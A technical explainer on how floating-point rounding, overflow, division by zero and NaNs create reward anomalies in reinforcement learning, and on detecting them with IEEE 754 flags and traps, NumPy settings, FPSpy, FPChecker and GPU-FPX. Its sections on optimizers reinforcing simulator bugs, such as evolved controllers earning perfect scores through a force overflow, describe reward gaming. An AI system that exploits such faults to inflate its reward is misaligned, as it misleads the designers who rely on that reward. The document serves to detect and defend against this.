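# Runtime floating-point checks for catching reward anomalies in reinforcement learning

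## How a floating-point fault turns into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error to raise a score. The reward function is the program that computes this score from what the agent does. It and the simulator it usually relies on use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to a fixed number of binary digits. The rounding usually shifts a reward by a few parts in a million, which has no practical effect. In certain states, however, it wipes out the correct digits of a difference or turns a small divisor into zero, and the program returns a reward far from what the designer's formula would give in exact arithmetic. This is a reward anomaly, a term that also covers rewards that are far off because the simulated physics is wrong. Runtime floating-point checks monitor a program's arithmetic as it runs and report the operations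 that go wrong.

### Floating-point numbers and their exceptions

A floating-point number is stored in base-two scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the digits. An ordinary number has the value ±1.fraction × 2^exponent. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, defines a 32-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, enough for about seven decimal digits. Its 64-bit format has 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the fraction, enough for nearly sixteen digits. Simulators and neural networks often use the 32-bit format because it is faster and takes half the memory.

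The 32-bit format has 2^23 (about 8.4 million) evenly spaced numbers between each power of two and the next, so the spacing doubles at every power of two. The spacing is roughly 0.00000012 between 1 and 2, and 2^-7, or 0.0078125, between 65,536 and 131,072. From 16,777,216 upwards it is at least 2, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 returns 16,777,216. When the exact result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division falls between two neighbouring numbers, the processor by default returns the nearer one, so a single operation is wrong by at most half the spacing.

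A rounding error of half a spacing is small relative to the number itself, but it can be large relative to the difference between two such numbers. When a program subtracts one rounded number from another that is nearly equal, the matching leading digits cancel, and what remains consists largely of earlier rounding errors. This loss of correct digits is called cancellation. The subtraction itself may be exact, but it removes the large common part that made the earlier errors relatively small.

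The format also reserves some bit patterns for values that are not ordinary numbers. Positive and negative infinity represent results beyond the format's range and have their own arithmetic rules. For instance, a finite number divided by infinity gives zero. NaN, "not a number", is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. It passes through most later arithmetic, so a sum that includes one NaN is also NaN. Any greater-than, less-than or equal-to comparison with NaN is false, so a check for whether it is greater than 10 fails, as does a check for whether it is less than 10.

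IEEE 754 names five events that it calls exceptions. The word suggests a crash, but by default the program carries on with a substitute result:

- Invalid operation: the operation has no defined answer, as with 0/0, infinity minus infinity or the square root of a negative number. The result is a NaN.
- Division by zero: the program divides a finite, non-zero number by zero. The result is an infinity.
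- Overflow: the result exceeds the largest finite number, about 3.4 × 10^38 in 32 bits and 1.8 × 10^308 in 64. Under default rounding the result is an infinity.
- Underflow: the result is not zero but lies too close to zero for the format to hold at full precision, below about 1.2 × 10^-38 in 32 bits. The program continues with fewer digits or with zero.
- Inexact: the rounded result differs from the exact one. This happens in 1/3 and in most everyday arithmetic, so a numerical program raises it almost constantly.

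### Why an optimizer finds the errors that pay

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule (today usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to an action. The environment, most often a simulator, computes the result of each action and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. One run of the policy in the environment, with its states, actions and rewards, is called a rollout. The training algorithm collects many rollouts and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high total reward more likely. Because the algorithm has access only to the computed reward, it reinforces both a gait that scores well because the robot walks efficiently and one that scores well because a divisor has rounded to zero. It reinforces the second more strongly if its reward is larger. Rounding errors fall on both sides of the true value, but they do not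 average out under optimization, because training favours behaviour whose reward the errors inflate over behaviour whose reward they reduce.

The same holds for evolutionary algorithms, which keep, vary and recombine the candidates that score best on a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in that field and remarks that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the experimenter wanted. In one group of cases, the loophole was a bug in a simulator or in hardware. Many such bugs involve no infinity or NaN, as when simulated swimmers gained energy from accumulated integration errors, but one case involved a number that grew too large.

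### The overflow that landed aircraft

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, was evolving control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. Feldt thought the problem was difficult and expected evolution to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm had no apparent bug. The fault was in the physics simulator's calculation of the force when the aircraft's hook attaches to the cable. When a controller created an enormous force, the calculation overflowed and sometimes gave a force of zero. Zero force means no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the fitness function gave a perfect score to what would have been a disastrous landing.

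*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes what appears to be the same system, but on a runway instead of the aircraft carrier that Lehman and colleagues describe. The controller runs once for every 10 metres of cable. It has to stop aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g or exceeding the aircraft's structural limit. The simulator advances in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, and the fitness function adds up penalties for violations, so a perfect controller scores zero. With 1,000 programs, 200 generations and 25 test landings per program, one run simulates about five million landings, and selection keeps whichever programs score best.

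It is harder to tell which kind of arithmetic was at fault. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow in their heading, but they explain it by "the fact that numbers too large to store in memory roll over to zero". Under IEEE 754, floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, whereas fixed-width integers roll over. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, for example, 65,536 × 65,536 gives exactly 0. An integer would also have been easier to overflow, since the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, is only about 6,000 times the cable limit in newtons, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is more than 10^30 times that limit. The evolved programs could still have exceeded the floating-point maximum, because in half of the settings of the published experiment they could use the exponential function, and e^89 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

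If the overflow did happen in floating point, some later step must have turned the infinity into zero or into a value that scored the same as zero. Dividing a finite number by the infinity would give zero. Subtracting one infinity from another would give a NaN, and a rule that applies a penalty when the force is greater than the limit would then apply none, because the comparison is false. Java also turns a NaN into 0 when converting it to an integer. Feldt had ported his simulator from C to Java, and for a follow-up study, *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998), he compiled the Java environment back into C for speed. The two languages have different rules for integer overflow and for conversions between number types, and it is unclear from the anecdote which version of the code or which type of number was involved. A tool that watches for floating-point exceptions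 would have reported an infinity at the operation that first produced it, but it would have missed a wrapped integer, because integer arithmetic raises no floating-point exceptions.

The story has a second gap. Under the penalties Feldt published, low forces alone do not produce a perfect score, because the aircraft must also stop before the cable runs out, and an aircraft with no force acting on it does not slow down. Either the false zero entered the calculation of strain while the calculation of motion used some other quantity, or the 1997 fitness function differed from the later one.

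The published results support the suspicion that the early controllers were too good. Of the 80 programs that Feldt reported on in 1998, the best failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings and the average one on about 1,300. Feldt also warned that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because it judges every program and is therefore a single point of failure. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) found that none of 400 evolved controllers broke the cable limit, and suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. The suggestion is reasonable, since many of those controllers did fail on the limits for the hook and the pilot, so the simulator was evidently computing large forces by then. But it depends on the force calculation being right, and the score does not reveal whether it is, because a truly low force and a force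 that an overflow has set to zero both avoid the penalty.

### The energy meter

Since the aircraft story leaves its own arithmetic uncertain, a constructed example, in which every digit is known, serves better for comparing tools. Suppose that a designer wants a robot to travel far on little energy and sets the reward for each step to

reward = metres moved / (meter reading after − meter reading before).

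The meter stores the total energy the robot has used since it was switched on, in joules, as a 32-bit floating-point number. It now reads 100,000 J. Near that value, adjacent floating-point numbers are 0.0078125 J apart, so the meter can only change in multiples of that amount. Four things can then go wrong. The fourth occurs under a variant of the reward that penalizes the robot for its total metered energy.

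| Case | What the robot does | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | Exceptions raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | Moves 1 m for 0.01 J | 100 | 128 | Inexact |
| Infinite | Moves 1 m for 0.003 J | 333 | Infinity | Inexact, division by zero |
| NaN | Stands still and uses 0.003 J | 0 | NaN | Inexact, invalid operation |
| Frozen meter | Takes 1,000 steps of 0.003 J each | Charge for 3 J | No charge | Inexact |

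In the rounded case, the robot's 0.01 J amounts to 1.28 spacings, and the meter advances by one. The new reading is wrong by about 0.002 J in 100,000, or two parts in a hundred million, which is too small to notice on the meter. After the subtraction, the same 0.002 J is an error of 22 per cent in the energy used. This effect, called cancellation, is hard to detect because the subtraction and the division of 1 by 0.0078125 are both exact and raise no exception. Only the earlier addition to the meter raises one. That addition may happen in the simulator, far from the reward function, and it raises the "inexact" exception, which ordinary arithmetic raises all the time.

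The error can also lower the reward. A step of 1 m for 0.004 J should earn 250, but 0.004 J is slightly more than half a spacing, so the meter again advances by one spacing and the reward is again 128. Any consumption between about 0.0039 and 0.0117 J per metre earns the same 128, so saving energy within that band does not raise the reward. Just below the band, the energy used is less than half a spacing, so the reading does not change, the program divides by zero, and the reward becomes infinite. If the robot has not moved either, the numerator is also zero and the result is a NaN.

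In the frozen-meter case, every value the program handles is finite and plausible. Each addition of 0.003 J rounds back to 100,000, so the meter still shows 100,000 after a thousand of them. If the robot had used the same 3 J all at once, the meter would have recorded all of it, because 3 J is exactly 384 spacings. The variant reward therefore favours a policy that splits its effort into amounts too small for the meter to register.

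A 64-bit meter would fix all four cases at this reading, where its spacing is about 1.5 × 10^-11 J, but the formula would still have no defined value for a robot that uses no energy. At a reading of 100 J, the 32-bit meter records a step of 0.003 J to within about 0.1%. Just below 65,536 J it records the same step as 0.0039 J, which gives a reward of 256, and past 65,536 J it records no change. A runtime check examines only the inputs on which the program runs, so it can report the infinite reward only if some rollout takes that small step after the meter has passed 65,536 J. By contrast, a proof about the program would cover every reading and every step.

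## Exception flags and traps on the processor

The runtime check with the least overhead is built into the processor. When a floating-point instruction raises one of the five IEEE 754 exceptions, the processor sets that exception's flag, a bit in a status register. Setting the flag takes no extra time, and the program can read it later, though most programs ignore it. On many processors, a program can also enable a trap, which interrupts it at the instruction that raised the exception.

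### Reading the flags from C

In the infinite case of the energy meter, the reward function divides 1 by 0. The processor sets the division-by-zero flag, writes infinity as the result and continues with the next instruction. The flag stays set until the program clears it, so code at the end of the step can still detect the division by zero, even after thousands of other operations.

C has had standard functions for this since 1999. A program starts with all flags clear and in a mode that continues after exceptions, according to the Linux man-pages' *fenv(3)*. To learn about one stretch of code, the programmer clears the flags before it and tests them after it:

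```c
#include <fenv.h>

feclearexcept(FE_ALL_EXCEPT);

simulate_step(&robot);                  /* also updates the meter */
float energy = robot.meter - meter_before;
float reward = metres / energy;

int raised = fetestexcept(FE_DIVBYZERO | FE_INVALID | FE_OVERFLOW);
if (raised & FE_DIVBYZERO) { /* infinite case */ }
if (raised & FE_INVALID)   { /* NaN case */ }
```

The pattern follows the example in *Examining the FPU status word*, a page in the manual for the GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use. `fetestexcept` returns zero if none of the named exceptions has happened since the flags were last cleared. Without the first line, which clears the flags, a division by zero from hours earlier would appear to have happened during the current step.

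A flag records that an exception happened at least once, but not where, how often or with which numbers. It stays set even if later calculations replace the bad value, so it can reveal errors that a check of the finished reward would miss. For example, if the designer caps rewards at 10, an infinity from division by zero becomes an ordinary 10. A test for infinite rewards then finds nothing, but the division-by-zero flag is still set. Likewise, if the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator happened in floating point, the overflow flag would have stayed set despite the false zero.

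Most arithmetic on an existing infinity or NaN raises no new exception. If the simulator produced a NaN before the program cleared the flags, the NaN can therefore reach the reward without setting any flag, and only a direct test of the reward, such as C's `isnan`, catches it.

### Stopping at the faulty operation

By default the processor masks all five exceptions, which means that it sets the flag and continues. The GNU C Library has a function that unmasks chosen ones:

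```c
#define _GNU_SOURCE
#include <fenv.h>

feclearexcept(FE_ALL_EXCEPT);
if (feenableexcept(FE_DIVBYZERO | FE_INVALID | FE_OVERFLOW) == -1) {
    /* traps are not available: fall back on the flags */
}
```

`feenableexcept` is an extension to standard C. Clearing the flags before calling it matters here too, because the GNU C Library does not specify whether enabling a trap whose flag is already set triggers the trap immediately.

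With these traps on, the processor interrupts the program before the division of 1 by 0 can write infinity as its result. The operating system then sends the program a SIGFPE signal, which terminates it unless the programmer has provided a handler. A debugger attached to the program shows the exact division and its operands. The step produces no reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to learn from.

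Continuing after a trap is harder. If the handler returns, the operating system restarts the same instruction, which traps again. The handler can instead jump to a recovery point elsewhere in the program, but in C++ this skips the clean-up code of the objects it leaves behind, and the program runs slowly if it traps often. In *Floating-Point Error Handling in C++*, Johnny's Software Lab timed a loop of square roots in which a few inputs were negative. The plain loop took 0.045 seconds, and testing every result for NaN raised that to 0.046. Trapping and jumping back into the loop took 6.56 seconds, partly because the recovery point inside the loop stopped the compiler from optimizing it and partly because the operating system has to deliver each signal. The lab recommends traps only for abandoning a whole computation at the first error.

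The GNU C Library's manual describes trapping in C as "not very useful" because IEEE 754 calls for a trap handler to receive the details of the operation and be able to supply a result, and C signals allow neither. This is a fair objection to repairing a reward inside a handler in portable C. It is weaker for diagnosis, since Linux gives the handler the contents of the processor's registers, including the address of the instruction.

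### Processors that only set flags

The x86-64 processors in most desktop machines and servers support both flags and traps. On Arm processors, traps are optional. Bennée, in *Comment 4 for bug 1836078*, quotes the architecture manual's rule for the bit that enables the overflow trap. On a processor without trapping, the bit always reads as zero and ignores writes. Software can therefore check for traps by setting the bit and reading it back, provided that the machine follows the rule. The emulator QEMU used to break the rule by returning whatever value a program had written. Maydell (2019) fixed this error after it disrupted the NetBSD operating system's automatic tests.

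Arm also treats an exception's flag differently when its trap is enabled. *AArch64 fpcr* (2026), a copy of Arm's register reference, specifies that when the processor takes the trap on very small inputs, it does not update the corresponding flag. Code that enables a trap and later reads the same exception's flag may therefore miss the event on Arm.

RISC-V, an open processor design, has the five flags but no traps for them in its base specification, so software must read the flags explicitly. According to riscv-software-src's *fflags* (2024), the designers considered instructions that branch directly on the flags but left them out to keep the design simple. A compiler could imitate a trap, but it would have to add several instructions around every floating-point instruction. A contributor to the forum thread *Trapping math for RISC-V* explains that the program would save and clear the flags,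 run the instruction, compare the new flags with the list of enabled traps, merge the old flags back in and call the handler if there is a match. The contributor knew of no architecture on which anyone had tried this.

A simulator tested with traps on an x86-64 workstation may therefore run without them on an Arm server, and the only sign is that `feenableexcept` returns −1. NVIDIA's GPUs lack even the flags (Laguna, 2019, *Tools and Techniques for Floating-Point Analysis*).

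### Python and NumPy

Many reward functions are written in Python, where the same formula behaves differently depending on the type of its numbers. In plain Python, `1.0 / 0.0` and `0.0 / 0.0` both raise a `ZeroDivisionError` because the interpreter checks the divisor before dividing, without reading the processor's flags. The check covers only division by zero, so `1e308 * 10` returns infinity and subtracting one infinity from another returns NaN, both without raising an error.

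Simulators usually return their values as NumPy numbers or arrays. NumPy is Python's standard library for numerical arrays, and it takes over the division as soon as one of the two operands is a NumPy value. It clears the processor's flags before an operation, reads them afterwards and then acts on its own settings. NumPy's *Floating point error handling* gives the defaults:

| NumPy setting | Event | Default |
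|---|---|---|
| `divide` | Division by zero | Warn |
| `invalid` | Invalid operation, producing a NaN | Warn |
| `over` | Overflow | Warn |
| `under` | Underflow | Ignore |

There is no setting for the inexact exception. For each of the four events the programmer can choose to ignore it, print a warning, raise an error, call a function, print directly to the screen or write to a log. To make the energy-meter reward fail loudly, the designer can wrap it as follows:

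```python
with np.errstate(divide='raise', invalid='raise', over='raise'):
    reward = metres / (meter_after - meter_before)
```

In the infinite and NaN cases, this raises a `FloatingPointError`, where the default is to return infinity or NaN with a warning. The warning is easy to overlook in training because Python, by default, prints a warning from a given line of code only the first time. A policy that collects a million infinite rewards may therefore leave one line in the log. NumPy also reads the flags only once per operation, so if one array holds the energy use of 4,096 simulated robots, the message does not identify which robot's divisor was zero.

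NumPy keeps its floating-point error settings separately for each thread or asynchronous task, so a designer who chooses `raise` in the main thread should set it again in every worker that computes rewards. Using `errstate` inside the reward function does this automatically.

NumPy can also detect overflow in operations on single integers, even though integer overflow sets no IEEE 754 flag. The same settings control how it handles these errors. In an example from its documentation, multiplying the 16-bit integers 32,000 and 3 should give 96,000, but that does not fit in 16 bits, so the result wraps around to 30,464. With `over='raise'`, NumPy raises an error instead. Integers in arrays still wrap around silently. If the force in the aircraft simulator was a wrapped integer, this check would have reported the overflow, provided the calculation was scalar.

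### The four energy-meter cases

The flags a program finds depend on whether it monitors only the reward function or also the simulator's addition to the meter, where the rounding happens.

| Case | Flags if only the reward function is monitored | Flags if the meter update is included | With traps for division by zero, invalid and overflow | NumPy's default, 32-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | None | Inexact | Continues | No warning, reward 128 |
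| Infinite | Division by zero | Inexact, division by zero | Stops at the division | Warning, reward infinity |
| NaN | Invalid | Inexact, invalid | Stops at the division | Warning, reward NaN |
| Frozen meter | None | Inexact | Continues | No warning, no charge |

Flags and traps reliably catch the infinite and NaN cases at the right operation. The other two cases raise only the inexact flag, and monitoring more of the program does not make that flag more informative. Even a test around only the addition to the meter would find the flag set on almost every step, because it stays clear only when the format can hold the sum exactly. It would be set both at a reading of 100 J, where the rounding is harmless, and at 100,000 J, where rounding can erase the whole step. The flag is a single bit, so it does not record the size of the error or how that error will affect a later subtraction.

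### What makes the flags unreliable

The semantics above describe the processor, but compilers rearrange arithmetic for speed before the program runs. By default, they treat a division as having no effect other than its result. In the C example, the compiler may therefore move the division below the call to `fetestexcept`, so that the program tests the flag before the division has set it. In *Handling floating point exceptions in RISC-V using compiler*, Bradbury (2019) told a developer who wanted to add checks that LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, by default transforms code on the assumption that exceptions are ignored. A developer of GCC, the other main open-source compiler, wrote similarly in a discussion of its manual, *doc: Clarify FENV_ACCESS pragma semantics*, that "we don't really support inspecting the IEEE exceptions state".

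To address this, the C standard provides the directive `#pragma STDC FENV_ACCESS ON`, which tells the compiler that the program reads the flags. Compilers support it inconsistently, as Johnny's Software Lab notes. Their strict modes, such as `-ffp-model=strict` in Clang and `/fp:strict` in Microsoft's compiler, give stronger guarantees but rule out many optimizations. Another practical option is to put the reward function in a separately compiled file and call it between clearing and testing the flags, because the compiler cannot move arithmetic out of a function whose code is unavailable to it. Link-time optimization, which works across files, can remove this protection.

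The option `-ffast-math` is more dangerous because it lets the compiler assume that infinities and NaNs never occur. The compiler may then remove the operation that would have set the flag, and may also delete an `isnan` test as unnecessary. Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González (2025), in *FloatGuard*, measured the effect with an exception detector for AMD GPUs. With `-ffast-math` and an option that replaces extremely small values with zero, the number of exceptions fell by 37.3 per cent across 56 benchmark programs and by 47 per cent across 500 artificial ones. The lower count does not mean the programs became more accurate, and some raised different or additional exceptions. Even ordinary optimization can hide exceptions. The detector found none in two of the 500 artificial programs, because the compiler had calculated the offending operations during compilation in one and deleted them as unused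 in the other.

Vectorized code, in which one instruction processes several numbers at once, has the opposite problem of setting flags for unused results. The processor combines the exceptions from all the numbers into one set of flags. Suppose a reward function returns zero if the energy is zero and otherwise divides the distance by the energy. A vectorizing compiler that ignores exceptions may carry out the division for every robot, then discard the results where the energy was zero. The rewards are correct, but the division still sets the division-by-zero flag. The same happens in NumPy with `np.where(energy > 0, metres / energy, 0)`, because Python evaluates the whole division before `np.where` selects from it.

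Checking flags can also slow vectorized code down. Johnny's Software Lab tested the flags after every 32 square roots and went back through a block only if it contained an invalid operation. With GCC, this took 0.049 seconds, compared with 0.045 seconds for the unchecked loop. Clang failed to vectorize the checked version, which took 0.186 seconds. Vectorizing it by hand cut the time to 0.049 seconds, so almost all of the slowdown came from the lost vectorization rather than from reading the flags.

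Checking the flags can also miss exceptions in programs that use threads or libraries. Each thread has its own status register, so exceptions in a worker thread that computes the reward don't set the main thread's flags. Libraries may also clear flags. NumPy does so before its own operations, and any C code that saves the floating-point settings with `fegetenv` and later restores them with `fesetenv` discards the exceptions raised in between. The C function `feupdateenv` restores the settings and keeps the new exceptions, but it only helps if the library uses it.

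Some exceptions are harmless. Underflow to zero is often the right answer for a negligible force. Collision code that tests whether a ray hits a box commonly divides by each component of the ray's direction, and when a component is zero, it relies on the resulting infinity to get the correct comparison. A trap on division by zero would stop such a simulator at the first horizontal ray, whose vertical component is zero. The designer then has to mask the exception around that routine or restrict the traps to the reward function, and either choice can let real faults in the exempted code go unreported.

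### FPSpy: watching finished programs

*Spying on the Floating Point Behavior of Existing, Unmodified Scientific Applications* (Dinda, Bernat and Hetland, 2020) presents FPSpy, a tool built to find out how often established programs raise the serious exceptions without anyone noticing. It works on compiled x86-64 programs under Linux and needs neither source code nor recompilation. The user names FPSpy in an environment variable, and the system loads it into the program at launch. FPSpy follows every new thread and process and writes a separate record for each thread.

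In aggregate mode, FPSpy clears the flags when a thread starts and reads them when it ends, so the record shows which exceptions happened at least once. This adds one register write and one register read per thread, plus a few milliseconds at the program's start and end.

Individual mode uses traps to locate each event:

1. FPSpy unmasks the exceptions of interest, and the program runs at full speed until an instruction raises one.
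2. The processor traps, and FPSpy's signal handler records the time, the instruction and its address, and the state of the flags.
3. The handler masks the exceptions again and switches the processor to single-step mode, in which it stops after every instruction.
4. The program resumes, and the instruction now completes with its normal default result.
5. The processor stops again straight afterwards. FPSpy clears the flags, unmasks the exceptions, leaves single-step mode and lets the program continue.

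The program computes the same values as it would without FPSpy. However, each recorded event requires entering the operating system twice, so an instruction that normally takes a few cycles takes several thousand.

The team ran seven scientific applications, each on one example problem: Miniaero (airflow), LAMMPS and GROMACS (molecules), LAGHOS (compressible gas), MOOSE (finite-element physics), WRF (weather) and ENZO (astrophysics). They also ran two benchmark suites, PARSEC and NAS, bringing the total to about 7.5 million lines of code. Only LAMMPS, MOOSE and the NAS benchmarks raised no exceptions other than inexact. ENZO produced roughly 3 to 12 NaNs per second for most of its run, and LAGHOS divided by zero in bursts that reached tens of thousands per second. In PARSEC, two programs that perform LU decomposition raised invalid-operation exceptions, and one that performs Cholesky decomposition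 divided by zero. Physics simulators also use these two standard methods for solving systems of equations.

These events do not prove that the results were wrong. Dinda and colleagues state that they had no correct answers to compare with and that they tested one compiler on one machine. An application may discard its NaNs, as the guarded reward above discards its unused divisions. The study does show that widely used programs can run to completion while raising exceptions that a developer would want to investigate. It also shows that developers rarely check for these exceptions. Several of the applications contained calls that control or read the floating-point state, but only WRF executed any during the tests.

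WRF also shows how a library or program can prevent a flag-based check from detecting exceptions. FPSpy's aggregate mode detected no exceptions in WRF, not even inexact, which is implausible for a weather model. WRF had altered the register during its run, and FPSpy is designed to withdraw when a program manipulates the floating-point state. Individual mode, which catches events as they arise, recorded more than six million inexact events in the same application.

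The overhead depends almost entirely on whether FPSpy records inexact events. Individual mode ran about as fast as the unmonitored program when it ignored them. Recording them made Miniaero take up to twice as long, even though FPSpy was active only part of the time, and slowed LAMMPS by a factor of 127. To limit the slowdown, the team sampled, turning FPSpy on for an average of 5 milliseconds and then off for an average of 100. The sampled runs still took about a week and produced some 2 terabytes of records, nearly all about rounding. They also missed the underflows and overflows that the unsampled runs had found in Miniaero. Sampling is adequate for estimating how common rounding is, but poor for finding the rare step on which a robot's energy use rounds to zero.

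According to FPSpy's public code repository (Dinda, *FPSpy*), the tool now also runs on Arm processors that have traps and on RISC-V processors with special added hardware, and an optional addition to the Linux kernel reduces the overhead of traps on x86-64. FPSpy can end the program at the first trap, which suits automated testing. By default, individual mode records only about the first 64,000 exceptions in a run. A simulator with bursts like those in LAGHOS could reach that limit within seconds on harmless divisions, long before a policy learned to exploit a harmful one, so a training run would need a higher limit or a narrower list of exceptions.

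For the energy meter, FPSpy's individual mode, with inexact events excluded, would record the time and instruction of every infinite or NaN reward with little overhead, and the designer could use the times to find the affected rollouts. FPSpy would work best on a simulator written in C or C++ that runs in its own process. If the reward function runs in Python with NumPy, FPSpy would probably disable itself early on, because it does so when a program uses the flags itself, and NumPy routinely clears and reads them.

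## Detecting exceptions on GPUs

Processor flags, traps, FPSpy and NumPy's error settings all rely on the CPU's status register. Many simulators now run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of robots at once and also compute their rewards. A GPU has its own arithmetic units, so a division by zero there can make a robot's reward infinite without setting a flag on the CPU or triggering a trap enabled there.

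### What the hardware records

A GPU program consists of kernels, which are functions that the CPU launches and many threads run in parallel, for example with one thread per robot. According to NVIDIA's programming guide, which Laguna reproduces, the company's GPUs have no mechanism for detecting that a floating-point exception has occurred. They always behave like a CPU with its exceptions masked, but they have no status register to read afterwards and no signal to interrupt the program, so software has to find exceptions by inspecting the results.

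AMD's GPUs have registers for detecting exceptions, as Miao and colleagues explain. The mode register turns on traps for chosen kinds of exception, and the trap status register accumulates exceptions until the program clears it. The registers cover the five IEEE 754 exceptions, integer division by zero, and subnormal inputs, which are too close to zero for the format to hold at full precision.

Using these registers by hand is laborious. Traps are off by default, and the mode register resets at the start of every kernel, so each kernel has to turn them on again. The address the GPU reports after a trap may be past the instruction that caused it. The program also cannot resume after a trap, which rules out FPSpy's method of recording an event and continuing.

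### FPChecker: checks added by the compiler

The first exception checker for NVIDIA GPUs was FPChecker, which Ignacio Laguna developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and released in 2019. It extends the Clang compiler. Laguna (2023), in *Mitigating Numerical Inconsistencies and Exceptions in Heterogeneous HPC Systems*, sets out how it builds a program:

1. FPChecker adds a file of checking functions to the source code.
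2. Clang translates the program into its intermediate code and optimizes it.
3. FPChecker finds the floating-point instructions that remain and inserts a call to a checking function for each.
4. The linker merges duplicate checking functions and produces an executable, which carries out the checks as it runs.

FPChecker inserts its checks after optimization, so they apply to the arithmetic the program actually performs. In one of Laguna's examples, an optimizing compiler replaced a/b with a × (1/b). With values around 10^-309, the new expression produced a NaN, and the program took a different branch at the comparison that followed. A check on the original division would have missed the fault.

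FPChecker began as an exception checker and did not compare results with higher-precision shadow values. The 2019 version reported infinities, NaNs and subnormal numbers with the source line and the operation, and warned of results close to the limits of the format. By default it aborted the kernel at the first error, much as a trap stops a CPU program. With another option, the program continued somewhat more slowly and FPChecker reported further errors.

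Later versions of FPChecker also count the digits lost to cancellation. To find the number of leading bits lost, they subtract the result's exponent from the larger of the operands' exponents. When the energy meter advances by one spacing at 100,000 J, the operands have exponent 16 and the difference has exponent −7, so the subtraction cancels 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits. By default, FPChecker reports a cancellation only when it removes at least ten digits. A non-zero 32-bit result cannot reach that threshold, because the format holds only about seven digits, so the designer would have to lower it. A threshold of six digits would report the step at 100,000 J but ignore the same step at 100 J, where the subtraction cancels 13 bits, or about four digits. Cancellation is harmful when the operands were already rounded, but the count does not show whether they were. Large cancellations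 can also be common, and LULESH, a small fluid-dynamics program, produced 123 million reports in one test.

LLNL's *FPChecker* now also reports the source lines where rounding error accumulates. *Compiler Tools for Mixed-Precision Tuning* (Laguna, 2026) presents these reports as a guide to choosing which calculations need 64 bits. Such a report should flag the addition in the frozen-meter case, which no exception check can do.

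The reports, however, are probably not available for GPU code. The tool's description from May 2026 lists C, C++ and several systems for parallel CPU programs but not CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, though a page on LLNL's website still lists it. Build instructions reposted by SkillsMP use separate options for exception checks and rounding-error tracking, and the option for exceptions loads a CPU library. A designer whose simulator also compiles for the CPU could generate the reports there.

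### BinFPE and GPU-FPX: checks added to the finished program

Most high-performance GPU programs use NVIDIA's closed compiler, which FPChecker cannot extend. They also call libraries that NVIDIA distributes only as machine code. *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) describes two tools that avoid both obstacles by instrumenting the compiled binary. Both build on NVBit, an NVIDIA framework that loads before the program's other libraries and intercepts its calls to the GPU driver. When the program launches a kernel, NVBit inserts instructions into the machine code.

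BinFPE, the older tool, copies the result of every floating-point arithmetic instruction to the CPU and checks it there. The volume of data can overwhelm the connection between the two processors, and on some programs BinFPE hangs. GPU-FPX moves the check onto the GPU:

1. After each supported instruction, the inserted code tests the result for NaN, infinity or a subnormal number.
2. If it finds one, it looks up the instruction's location, the kind of exception and the number format in a 4-megabyte table in GPU memory.
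3. If the combination is new, it records it and sends a report to the CPU while the program is still running.
4. If the combination is already in the table, it sends nothing.

Division needs a special rule because NVIDIA GPUs perform it in software, starting with an approximate reciprocal of the divisor. GPU-FPX reports a division by zero when that reciprocal is infinite or NaN. It would therefore probably also report a division by zero in the energy meter's NaN case, where a CPU's flags would show only an invalid operation.

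The table saves time but discards information that a reward designer would want. It does not record which thread raised an exception or how often, so a report identifies the division but not which robot was affected. The table also allows only one report per location. If a division first produces a harmless infinity that later code discards, a subsequent harmful one from the same division goes unreported.

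Li and colleagues ran GPU-FPX on 151 programs, using the inputs supplied with the programs. They reported exceptions in 26, counting the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of one program separately. Their abstract calls these "26 serious exceptions", but 14 of the programs produced only subnormal numbers. The other 12 produced NaNs, infinities or divisions by zero. Three of those 12 came from public bug reports about NaNs, so nine were new finds. An abstract of the work on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory website gives different totals of 115 programs and 22 unhandled exceptions.

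The team could diagnose the new exceptions in four programs. In two, they were harmless because the program already handled its infinities or NaNs. The other two were matrix decomposition routines, in which a zero in the input led to a division by zero, then an infinity and finally a NaN in the output. Judging the exceptions in the remaining programs required their developers' knowledge. These programs included Laghos, the gas simulation that also divided by zero under FPSpy.

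GPU-FPX slowed more than 60 per cent of the programs by less than a factor of ten, while BinFPE did so for about 40 per cent. On average, GPU-FPX was 16 times faster than BinFPE according to the abstract, or 12 times according to the summary of results. Much of the remaining slowdown comes from NVBit, which has to recompile the instrumented kernel at every launch. To reduce this slowdown, GPU-FPX can instrument a kernel on only one launch in every *k*. BinFPE took six hours to check one recommendation program, and GPU-FPX took 70 minutes. With *k* = 256, GPU-FPX took five minutes and lost no exceptions.

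This kind of sampling suits a simulator, which launches the same kernels at every step, but it can miss rare events. With *k* = 64, it missed some of the serious exceptions in three of the 12 programs that had them, including the only NaN in one program. A fault that a policy has learned to exploit recurs in many rollouts, so the sampler has many chances to catch it. Even then, regular sampling can keep missing the fault if the sampling interval lines up with the rollout length. If every rollout lasts 1,024 steps and the reward kernel runs once per step, *k* = 64 checks the same 16 steps of every rollout. An odd value such as 61 would eventually check them all.

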